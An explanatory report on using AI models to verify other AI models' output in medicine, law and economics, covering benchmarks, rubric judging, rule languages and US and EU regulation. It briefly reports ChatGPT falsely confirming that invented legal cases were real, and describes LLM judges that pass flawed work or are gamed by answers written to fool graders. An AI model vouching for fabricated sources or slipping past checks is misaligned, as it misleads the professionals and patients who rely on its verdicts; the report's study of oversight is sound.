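Twelve physicians rated 840 AI outputs from six tasks, which included answering questions about medicines, summarising X-ray reports and translating hospital notes into Spanish. They gave each output one of four levels, from no risk to high risk, and the models had to assign the same level. To get enough errors of every severity, the researchers had told the model that wrote the outputs to put mistakes into about three-quarters of them, and the physicians didn't know which ones.

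The researchers scored the verifiers by F1, where a perfect score is 1. For each risk level, F1 combines the share of outputs at that level that the verifier identifies with the share of its assignments to that level that are correct. MedGemma scored 0.482 and Gemma 0.459, so medical training helped only a little, and some of the difference could be chance. Llama 3.3, a larger general model, scored 0.480.

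MedGemma's biggest advantage was on questions about medicines, where it scored 0.462 against Gemma's 0.398. In the other five tasks, the verifier could compare the output with a source text, such as the X-ray report. Questions about medicines come without one, so the verifier has to know the answer. If medical knowledge helps a verifier at all, it should help with these questions, which include the nurse's.

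Aali and colleagues then trained several models to check medical text, using a method called MedVAL. They had GPT-4o write one output without errors and one with errors of a chosen severity. GPT-4o then rated the severity of the errors in both, and the researchers kept the examples whose ratings closely matched the severity they had requested. No physician labelled any of the training data.

This training helped small models much more than medical training had helped Gemma. Qwen3-4B, a general model, rose from 0.428 to 0.527, well above MedGemma, which is almost seven times larger. It also improved on two of the three tasks the training had left out. But like Med-V1, Qwen3-4B seems to have become a better medical verifier mainly by learning to imitate a stronger general model, in this case GPT-4o. When it learned from examples it had written and rated itself, its score rose only to 0.433.

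GPT-4o had less to gain. Its own score rose from 0.545 to 0.587 after the training, and it became no better at the simpler decision a safeguard has to make, which is whether an output is safe to use. The researchers counted the two lower risk levels as safe and the two higher ones as unsafe:

| Verifier | Catch rate, before training | Catch rate, after | False alarm rate, before | False alarm rate, after |
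|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6% | 91.9% | 4.0% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 78.8% | 34.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% | 83.9% | 35.7% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 78.4% | 84.8% | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 79.2% | 13.9% | 9.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o Mini improved on both measures, but GPT-4o became more lenient. If 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers were unsafe, the trained GPT-4o would raise about 40 fewer false alarms than the original but let about four more unsafe answers through, so a hospital might well prefer the original.

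These results fit the idea that practice at checking helps more than medical training, at least for small models. They don't prove it, because no single experiment separates the two. An experiment that did would compare four versions of one model: one trained in medicine, one trained to check answers in other fields, one trained in both, and one trained in neither. It would also need to include a large current model, since the gains in these experiments shrank as the models got stronger.

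### Looking things up

A verifier without medical training can still consult medical evidence. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan et al., 2025) used a general model, Llama 3.1 70B, to check summaries of patients' hospital stays. The system compares each statement in a summary with related facts from the notes in that patient's record.

In one example, according to an AI-written summary, doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the notes showed that they had done it for a procedure. Medical training would not have revealed the error. The summary's explanation was medically plausible, so a verifier without the notes would probably have accepted it.

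The model agreed with clinicians much more often when it saw more of the record. Its verdicts on AI-written summaries matched the clinicians' majority verdict 70.9% of the time when it had five facts for each statement, and 88.8% of the time when it had 50. The trend suggested that more facts would have raised agreement further.

The model could still misread what it found. One statement said that a patient was confused because he had taken Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. When the system listed the facts by relevance, the model rejected the statement because the notes attributed the confusion to an infection. When the system listed them by date, the model accepted the statement and cited a nurse's note. The note recorded that the patient had taken the pill but did not say that it caused his confusion.

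VeriFact also treats the record as true, although records contain old mistakes that staff have copied from note to note. And like other methods that check one claim at a time, it can't detect what a summary leaves out.

The nurse's question differs because the minimum interval between doses is in the medical literature rather than in the child's record. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a verifier that can search medical textbooks and abstracts, read the results and search again before reaching a verdict. They rewarded verdicts that matched the labels, without specifying when the verifier should search or what it should look for.

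In one test, a small general model wrote 32 answers to each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The verifier removed the answers it classified as wrong, and the software took a majority vote among the rest. A single answer was right 61.0% of the time. Majority voting raised accuracy to 66.4% without the verifier and 75.3% with it.

Searching contributed little of this. In a separate comparison, a verifier trained without search reached 69.6%, and one trained with search reached 70.5%. This is probably because exam questions cover textbook knowledge, much of which the model has already learned. No model has learned a particular patient's record, so a hospital would probably gain more from connecting its verifier to patient records than to a medical library, although it would still want a drug reference for doses the model gets wrong.

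These scores measure how often the final answer was right, so they don't give a catch rate. Zhang and colleagues also compared their verifier only with other medical verifiers. A general verifier with the same training might have done as well.

### When clinicians disagree

To measure a medical verifier, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, and clinicians don't always agree on this. In the VeriFact study, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling about 13,000 statements, with three clinicians labelling each one. According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), the version since published in *NEJM AI* gives VeriFact 93.2% agreement with clinicians, compared with at most 88.5% among the clinicians.

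This makes VeriFact look better than a clinician, but the two figures measure different things. VeriFact's verdicts are compared with the majority verdict of three clinicians, which smooths out individual mistakes. The clinicians are compared with each other, so a mistake by either one counts as a disagreement. If each clinician is right with probability p and they make mistakes independently, two of them agree with probability:

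`a = p² + (1−p)²`

Two clinicians who are each right 94% of the time would therefore agree only about 89% of the time. Working backwards from the agreement rates in the 2025 version of the study gives a rough idea of how accurate each clinician was:

| AI-written summaries | Clinicians' agreement with each other | Estimated accuracy of one clinician | VeriFact's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
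| Single claims | 88.5% | about 94% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | about 92% | 92.7% |

By this estimate, VeriFact was about as good as one clinician on whole sentences and worse on single claims. That is still a good result for a general model that can read a record in seconds. Its agreement was lower on summaries written by doctors, who knew things about their patients that weren't in the notes.

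Clinicians also disagreed most about claims that might be unsupported, which are the ones that matter most for a safeguard. When at least one of the three marked a claim in an AI-written summary as unsupported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. A two-to-one split gives 33%, because only one of the three pairs agrees. So the three clinicians were rarely unanimous that a claim was unsupported, and most of the high overall agreement comes from claims that were plainly correct. An overall agreement of 90% is therefore weak evidence of a verifier's catch rate.

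In the study by Aali and colleagues, physicians agreed well on the level of risk overall, at 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.56 for summaries of patients' questions, a task on which the verifiers also tended to score poorly. The researchers also found that GPT-4o was no worse than a single physician, within a small margin. Both results are based on the 90 outputs that more than one physician rated.

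The scoping review by Li and colleagues found the same limit in other work. Model judges and clinicians agreed closely on structured tasks such as checking documentation, but much less on complex reasoning, where clinicians also disagreed with each other. In one study, agreement between a panel of models and clinicians was 0.47 on a scale up to 1, and agreement among the clinicians was 0.43. A verifier can hardly do much better than this when clinicians' opinions are the only standard.

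High agreement with clinicians also doesn't prove that a verifier is right. If most clinicians and the verifier have learned the same outdated advice, their shared error will count as a success. Clinicians could settle some of these cases by checking what happened to the patient, but none of these tests included that step.

### Evidence from hospitals

Most research on medical judging uses general models. Of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 43 used judges with no medical specialisation, and 27 used only OpenAI's GPT models. These choices reflect convenience and aren't evidence that general models work best. VeriFact's data release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), lists nine models tried as judges. All nine are general, so the study can't show whether a medical judge would have done better.

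Much of this research also lacks basic checks. In 13 of the 49 studies, no human expert helped validate the judge, and in the other 36 the median number of experts was three. Only 13 studies tested for any kind of bias, and only one looked for differences by patients' race, sex or income. A verifier could therefore miss more errors in advice for one group of patients and still pass nearly all of these evaluations.

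Only one of the 49 systems had reached routine use, and another four were prototypes. The experiments described here used exam questions, published case reports, and outputs that physicians rated separately from normal care. VeriFact used patients who had stayed at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and most of the available notes came from intensive care.

None of these experiments measured whether a verifier made patients safer. Aali and colleagues leave that to future studies in real clinical settings. A hospital could test this by using the verifier on some wards and not others, then counting the medication errors that reach patients and the delays that false alarms cause. The benefit could be much smaller than the catch rate suggests. An experienced nurse would probably notice that 1,800 milligrams of paracetamol is far too much for a small child, so having a verifier catch it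 too may prevent no harm. The verifier would do more good by catching the two-hour interval, which a tired nurse could more easily overlook.

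## Can expert-written criteria or rules turn a general model into a specialist checker?

A hospital can give a general model written medical knowledge instead of training a verifier in medicine. Its pharmacists could list dangerous mistakes in advice about medicines, such as "the interval between doses is too short" and "the answer doesn't ask about other medicines with the same ingredient". The model would then look for both mistakes in the chatbot's reply to the nurse, including the missing question, which claim-by-claim checking can't find. The pharmacists could correct the list without retraining the model, and keep using the list when the hospital switched to a newer model.

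### An error list for economics papers

Between January and April 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, two economists at the University of Zurich, used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating government policies around the world. Checking them all by hand would have cost too much, so in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) they tested whether language models could do it. They first wrote the CRED codebook, which classifies the errors such a paper can contain. For example, a paper may claim to use data from the US Census Bureau and to find an effect of 15 percentage points. Each claim is either true or false, so a good verifier should be able to catch a false one.

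A test of 80 verifier configurations measured how many known errors each one caught. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, caught about 30%. The best models caught about 83% by February 2026, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% in July. The lowest cost of catching half the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report these results for a single version of the codebook, so the improvement seems to come from better models rather than a better codebook. Comparing models can't show how much the codebook adds. That would require testing the same model with and without it.

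*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) comes closer to such a test, though it changed only the instructions. Two older models reviewed papers containing 145 verified errors. They caught 12.1% of the errors with ordinary instructions and 22.2% with instructions that emphasised verification.

The 99% figure applies to papers with one known error each, and catch rates fell when a paper had several. If a paper has ten errors and a verifier has an independent 99% chance of catching each one, it finds all ten about 90% of the time. With a 90% chance per error, it finds all ten only about 35% of the time.

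The AI-written papers seem to need a lot of correction. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes figures from The Economist in which an AI verifier found errors in all 1,000 papers and at least one severe error in 842. These counts depend on the verifier's flags being correct. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the flags to measure precision, but they used the older Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure for the model with the 99% catch rate.

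They also found that the verifiers' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to show when a person could skip the review.

A verifier may do much worse on errors that no codebook describes. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) asked several models to check four published theory papers, each containing an error that Toda had helped identify or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance. This doesn't prove that a list of errors would have helped, because Toda tested earlier models, and a false step in a theoretical argument may be harder to spot than a misreported number. The errors had also escaped the papers' human reviewers, which makes them a harder test than familiar kinds of mistakes.

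### Legal criteria that contain the answer

In May 2026 Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, released a test called the Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law, with more than 75,000 criteria written by experts, or about 60 per task.

One task concerns the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The AI agent has to find the clauses in the company's contracts that take effect when its ownership changes, then write a memo on the risks. The files include eight important contracts and other documents that may matter. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the files. One criterion is whether the memo reports that a licence would stop being exclusive after the sale.

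A general model judges each criterion as pass or fail, and the memo passes only if it satisfies them all. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal. Requiring every criterion to pass also prevents a correct dose from making up for a dangerous dosing interval, as it could with weighted scores.

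The criteria supply much of the legal expertise. To judge the one about the licence, the model only has to find the right statement in the memo, without reading the licence or knowing any contract law. But this also means that the rubric's 57 criteria together amount to a reference answer. A law firm couldn't check an AI's memo on a new deal this way until someone had found the issues and written the criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench has a similar limitation as a safeguard, because physicians wrote criteria only for its test conversations, so there are none for the nurse's next question.

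CRED's list is more useful for checking new work because it names kinds of error, and the verifier has to find instances of them. The verifier must therefore be more capable, since "a contract clause is missing from the analysis" is much harder to check than "the memo mentions the licence".

### How reliably do models apply the criteria?

Checking 57 criteria separately takes 57 calls to a model, which gets expensive. Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, looked for cheaper methods, using one agent's work on 40 LAB tasks with 2,348 criteria. They took the verdicts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as the standard and counted how often other models passed a criterion that Opus had failed:

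| Verifier | One criterion at a time | Whole rubric at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, revised instructions | 9.5% | 14.2% |

Judging the whole rubric at once cost about a tenth as much. DeepSeek tended to pass a criterion when the memo contained something related that didn't satisfy every part of the criterion. Revised instructions to break each criterion into parts and be cautious when the memo was unclear helped a little. Haiku's results show that detailed criteria don't make every general model a usable verifier.

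OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus on 95.7% of the criteria. Trivedy and colleagues suggest that this may be close to the practical limit, because some criteria aren't specific enough for models to apply consistently. But they compared the models with Opus, not with lawyers, so an error that Opus shared with another model would count as agreement.

Small mistakes add up when a memo has to satisfy every criterion. Suppose a verifier wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a memo satisfies, and its mistakes are independent. The share of flawless memos it rejects is:

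`1 − 0.99⁵⁷ = 44%`

The rule works better for catching bad memos. If the verifier misses 10% of failed criteria, a memo with one fault has at most a 10% chance of passing, and a memo with two has at most a 1% chance.

The firm Vals AI runs LAB on 120 private tasks with two models as judges. In its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads by satisfying 96.3% of the criteria, but it completes only 27.1% of the tasks. If each criterion independently had a 96.3% chance of passing, a task with 60 criteria would pass about 10% of the time, so the failures must cluster in some tasks. Some of these failures could be false alarms by the judges, which would lower the published scores.

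### Does the cited case exist, and does it support the point?

Some legal checks need no judgement at all, while others need a lawyer's:

| Question about a citation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look it up in a database |
| Do the quoted words appear in the ruling? | Search the text |
| Does the case support the point? | Read the ruling and interpret it |
| Has the memo overlooked a more important case? | Research the law |

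A program can handle the first two questions. But Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal research tools, points out that an AI answer can cite a real authority that doesn't support the point. It says that a score based only on pass-or-fail criteria can hide such failures, though it was promoting its own test, which aims to judge legal work as a whole. A criterion could require each case to support its point, but the verifier would then need the ruling and enough legal skill to interpret it.

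Even checking whether a source exists produces errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares tools for finding fabricated citations. On references from before 2024, a cheap program called bibtex-updater caught 82% of the fabrications with a false alarm rate of 5.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 caught more than 90%, but with a false alarm rate of 15.4%. If 2% of references were fabricated, about one in four of the program's flags would be correct, compared with about one in nine of Opus's.

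The program also costs hundreds of times less to run. A law firm could use such a program on every draft and reserve the more expensive model for court filings, where a fabricated case does more damage and a person can review the flags.

### Writing the rules as code

A model that reads a rule in English may interpret it differently from one day to the next. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, designed a language called ESL in which experts can state rules more exactly. Their example is Singapore's ban on chewing gum on railway premises:

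`InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)`

This means that if person x is on railway premises, x is not chewing gum. The expert also describes each term in plain English. A language model then reads a text and marks each term as true, false or unknown for each person. If Alex is chewing gum on a train, the model marks both terms as true for Alex, and an ordinary program detects that this contradicts the rule.

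A pharmacist could write two similar rules for the nurse's question:

`ParacetamolAdvice(x) ⇒ ¬IntervalUnderFourHours(x)`

`ParacetamolAdvice(x) ⇒ AsksAboutOtherMedicines(x)`

Here x is the chatbot's reply. The first rule would catch the two-hour interval. The second could catch the omission, but only if the pharmacist's description makes clear that the term is false when a reply never mentions other medicines. Otherwise ESL treats whatever a text leaves open as unknown, and an unknown term doesn't contradict a rule.

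Zhang and colleagues tested railway rules on 304 short scenarios, of which 280 contained a violation. Each model first judged the scenarios by itself, then read them again for the rule-checking program. A flag from either step counted:

| Model | Violations caught, model alone | With rules | False alarms, model alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 11.8% | 30.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 0% | 17.4% |
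| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 13.0% | 17.4% |

The gains are large for models that received no further training. Some of the improvement may not come from the rules, because a second look by the same model could also have caught more violations. The false alarm rates are also uncertain because, with only 24 harmless scenarios, one mistake changes the rate by about four percentage points.

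A second experiment shows how much the rules limit the system and how much the model reading the text does. Twelve models attempted 40 school problems on inequalities, and Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for three common mistakes. Their results add up to 144 wrong solutions, 61 of which contained a mistake that the rules covered. With DeepSeek-V3 reading the solutions, the system caught 45 of those 61 (74%), or 31% of all the wrong solutions. With the weaker Qwen 2.5 32B, the same rules caught 23. Catching any of the other 83 would have required more rules, even with a better model.

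A language model can also write the rules itself if people supply labelled examples. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) first has a model draft a few short Python programs that check outputs for a given task. The system runs the programs on labelled outputs, and the model examines examples of wrong outputs that passed and right ones that failed. The model then adds, removes or changes checks, and the system keeps the most promising sets for further revision. The final sets contain one to six checks.

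The researchers scored the checks by F1, here on a scale up to 100. They developed them on outputs from GPT-4.1, then applied them unchanged to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

| Task | Model writing the checks | First draft | After revision | On the other model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
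| Calling software functions | GPT-5.4 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| Calling software functions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| Following instructions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The last column is the better guide to performance on new outputs, because the system chose its checks by their scores on the labelled examples. GPT-5.4's checks for function calls fell to 49.7 in that column, the same as its first draft, so revising them had not improved the score on those outputs. A hospital that derived its rules from one chatbot's mistakes would have to retest them after replacing the chatbot.

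This method still needs pharmacists' expertise, but they would label several hundred of the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe instead of writing rules. They might find that easier, though they would also have to read the resulting programs to make sure the checks made medical sense.

### Should language models verify language models at all?

One argument for keeping language models out of verification wherever possible is that a second model can misread a source, accept an invented citation or share the first model's mistaken assumption. A fixed program always gives the same verdict on the same input, and a programmer can trace its mistakes to the rule responsible.

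*Veritas* (2026), which audited the official verifiers of several tests for AI agents, offers some support for this. One test, MCP-Atlas, uses a language model as its judge. On 72 of 500 tasks, the judge changed its verdict when given identical input again, and on 47 tasks it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently.

But the programs also had serious faults. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding test, hand-written checks gave full marks to the correct solution with one piece missing. In another test, Agents' Last Exam, the programs for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Because the programs were consistent, they repeated the same mistakes. To help find these faults, the auditors had a language model read each program and write answers designed to get the wrong score. A hospital could test its own rules this way before relying on them.

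The main objection to the argument is that a fixed rule catches only what its author thought of. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test on financial statements, a rule-based program raised no false alarms but missed errors outside its programmed checks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also raised no false alarms in one part of the test, and it caught every error visible in the statements.

Most of the other models did much worse with the same checklist. In seven of the fourteen complete runs, the model marked every statement as wrong, so it caught every error but its results were useless for telling correct statements from incorrect ones. A list of possible errors may bias a model toward finding errors, so anyone who writes one should also test it on correct answers.

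A checker can also combine fixed rules with a language model. *VeriLoop* (2026) describes such a system for checking AI-run research projects. In a test on 16 projects, the fixed checks stopped five of the seven defective ones at no cost, though they caught one of the five by luck. A language model then caught the other two and passed all nine sound projects. The sample is tiny, and the researchers already knew the five projects that the fixed checks stopped.

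The result on warnings may be more useful than the totals. When the researchers let every warning about a number block a project, two of the nine sound projects failed. They therefore let only the most precise rules block a project, and they pass other warnings to the model. A hospital could likewise have a program block any interval under four hours and let the model judge whether a reply should have asked about other medicines.

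### The cost of keeping criteria correct

Writing the rules can take little time in a narrow field. One researcher put 31 of the 53 railway regulations into ESL in three days, though the system doesn't cover the other 22. Zhang and colleagues call this a one-time effort, but someone would have to update the rules whenever the regulations changed. Medicine has far more rules than a railway, and many have exceptions.

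Criteria also contain mistakes. Harvey removed 17 criteria from LAB's private tasks because no answer could satisfy them. They were a tiny share of the several thousand criteria in the 120 tasks, but failing one criterion fails the whole task, so they could have made up to 17 tasks, or 14%, impossible to complete. Vals AI also found that the judges had been grading edits to Word documents without being able to see tracked changes, which show the text an agent inserted or deleted.

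The same criteria can produce different scores with different software and judges. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a separate version of the test with its own instructions and a single judge. Claude Fable 5 had the top score on that version in July, completing 14.2% of tasks. In November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 completed only 5.0% in Vals AI's version and ranked 37th of 44 models. Vals AI warns that its scores aren't comparable with those from the other version. A hospital should likewise not assume that another hospital's rubric will perform the same way with its own software.

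Someone also has to decide which additions to a list matter most. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* offers a way to estimate how common each kind of error is. If a verifier catches only 10% of one kind, the paper suggests assuming there are ten times as many as it found, so 5 flagged omissions would suggest about 50 in all. The estimate requires a catch rate for each kind of error and flags that are mostly correct, and it gives no information about kinds the verifier never catches.

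Errors that nobody has listed are the hardest to deal with. Suppose the chatbot recommends the right dose of paracetamol but calculates the volume for a syrup half as strong as the one it tells the nurse to use. The child would get double the dose, and neither of the pharmacist's two rules would catch the mistake. The hospital could ask the verifier to report any other danger it finds, but this brings back the uncertainty of relying on the model's own knowledge. The hospital could also have pharmacists regularly read a random sample of the replies that passed and add a rule for each new kind of mistake they find.

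## Why might regulators want verifiers tied to one field?

A regulator has to judge whether hundreds of hospitals can rely on the same verifier, while a hospital that writes its own rules for one can judge from its own cases how well they work. In high-stakes fields, regulators usually approve a product for a stated use. A verifier's maker might state its use as "checking AI-written replies to hospital nurses' questions about doses of common medicines for children."

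### From a stated use to an error rate

A verifier tied to one field has a stated use, so testers can try it on a fair sample of the cases it is meant to cover. If it checks answers for nurses on children's wards, a tester can collect questions those nurses have asked. The share of errors the verifier catches in that sample is a good guide to how it will do on their other questions. A general-purpose verifier can't be tested this way, because nobody can draw a fair sample of every question people might ask an AI system.

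Tying a verifier to one field also makes correctness easier to define. If the verifier checks only answers about drugs, hospital pharmacists can agree on a drug reference and on how far a dose may depart from it before the reply becomes dangerous, and they can label the whole test set. A verifier that also checked contracts and tax returns would need a different standard for each, and different experts to label the errors.

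A stated use also makes it easier to hold the maker liable. If the maker claims that its verifier misses at most 1% of dangerous dosing errors, a hospital that finds it missing 5% has evidence against the maker. The maker of a general-purpose verifier can reply that the hospital chose to use it for medicine and should have tested it first.

All of this concerns the maker's claim and does not require a model trained in medicine. A maker could test a general-purpose model for the stated use and seek approval for that use alone. The same model could later gain separate approvals for law or banking.

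### US rules on medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps professionals make clinical decisions, and the FDA's January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. To qualify, software must also work from medical information and support a health professional's decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the last criterion, that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

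A verifier that shows the nurse the warning "the interval is too short" and quotes the drug reference could meet these criteria. According to the blog DocNotes (2026), the FDA's examples of software that can fall outside the device rules include checks for drug interactions, a similar task. A verifier that silently withholds the chatbot's reply is a harder case, because it gives the nurse nothing to review. The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so it wouldn't apply if the hospital offered the same chatbot and verifier to parents at home.

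The January guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation, such as a dose, instead of a list of options. The 2022 version treated such software as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against it when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met, which might cover a reply of "180 mg".

The FDA's guidance doesn't address verifier models. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance doesn't mention artificial intelligence, and the law firm Frier Levitt notes that it doesn't directly address medical chatbots. The FDA would therefore regulate a verifier only if the verifier's own function made it a device, or if it were part of a chatbot that was a device. In the second case, the maker could presumably present the verifier as a safety measure.

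Makers also have less official advice about evidence than they did a year ago. The FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it issued the new guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, but most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list covers some credit scoring and AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not a tool that helps a law firm check a memo.

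The same regulation changed the definition of a "safety component", which now explicitly includes a part of an AI system whose purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. This seems to fit verifiers well, since one that stops dangerous doses has that purpose. But a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that EU product law covers and that needs an outside assessment. If the hospital's chatbot is a medical device of that kind, its verifier would be high-risk as well.

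A maker might try to avoid the duties by calling its verifier quality control, because the regulation excludes AI used solely for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety. The exclusion doesn't apply if a malfunction would endanger someone's health. A court might still have to decide whether a verifier that misses a dangerous dose has endangered the child, or only the chatbot that wrote the dose has.

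The maker of a high-risk system must declare the system's level of accuracy and the measure used in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level but gives no number. The choice of measure matters because if 10 of 1,000 replies are wrong, a verifier that passes every reply is 99% accurate but catches none of the errors. A hospital would need to know what share of dangerous errors the verifier catches and how often it flags correct replies.

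Article 15 also allows makers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. A verifier could plausibly count as redundancy, but the article doesn't require one.

Under Article 14 of the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override it. A verifier can help them decide what to look at, but it can't replace them. The Act comes closest to requiring a verifier for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and a second model can't do this for them.

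Responsibility can also move from the maker to the hospital. Under Article 25, an organisation takes on the maker's duties if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. If a device maker instead builds someone else's verifier into its product, the supplier must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the device maker needs. The supplier of a general-purpose verifier would then have to support a medical assessment even if it had never tested the verifier in medicine.

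A separate EU directive on product liability is due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. A verifier's maker could therefore be liable even if another company made the chatbot.

The EU also ties its human assessors to particular fields. The July regulation lists codes for types of product and types of AI, and an assessor may certify only the types its approval covers. An assessor approved only for AI in lifts can't certify AI in medical devices.

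### Bank regulators and independent validation

US bank regulators have asked for independent checks on models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance called SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that competent people who didn't build a model should criticise it and have enough influence to get it changed.

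On 17 April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance keeps effective challenge but puts less weight on organisational independence, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) observes. Reviews are now judged on their rigour rather than on which department the reviewers work in.

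SR 26-2 supports much of the case for giving a model a stated use. It advises developers to state a model's purpose clearly at the outset, and warns that using the model beyond that purpose adds risk. Under the guidance, banks should validate the models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret. They should also consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods, which is effectively a concern about shared errors.

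However, SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that acts as a verifier. It also excludes rule-based programs with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it wouldn't cover most fixed-rule verifiers either. It isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to work out many of the risks of AI themselves.

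The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners that applies mainly to generative AI and AI agents. ("Super intelligence" is a recent executive order's term for what the law calls artificial intelligence, so it includes quite ordinary systems.) The framework begins with a system's defined purpose and permitted use. It suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

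The OCC's framework would cover a bank's verifier as an AI system. The verifier could also count as a control on another system, because examiners using the framework consider what prevents unsafe or inappropriate actions. But the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so it doesn't require a bank to use a verifier.

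### Courts and lawyers

Courts mostly regulate the lawyer who signs a document and let that lawyer choose the software. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the law supports its arguments. The duty is the same whether a junior colleague or a language model wrote the draft.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was. The lawyer had in effect used ChatGPT to verify its own output. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

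Some judges made their own rules for AI-drafted text. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify that a human had checked any such text against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. A check by a verifier model wouldn't satisfy that order, however accurate the model was. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar rule for its own cases but decided in 2024 not to adopt it.

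The American Bar Association's non-binding Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is more flexible. How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal work may need less checking, though the lawyer remains responsible for the result. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool's contract summaries against a sample of the contracts may not need to reread every contract. Of all these bodies, the association comes closest to reducing the checking required for a field-specific tool with a measured error rate.

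### What a maker would have to prove

None of these rules requires anyone to use a verifier model. A maker might still need approval because its verifier counts as a medical device, or might want it in order to persuade hospitals to buy. For the medication verifier, the evidence could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
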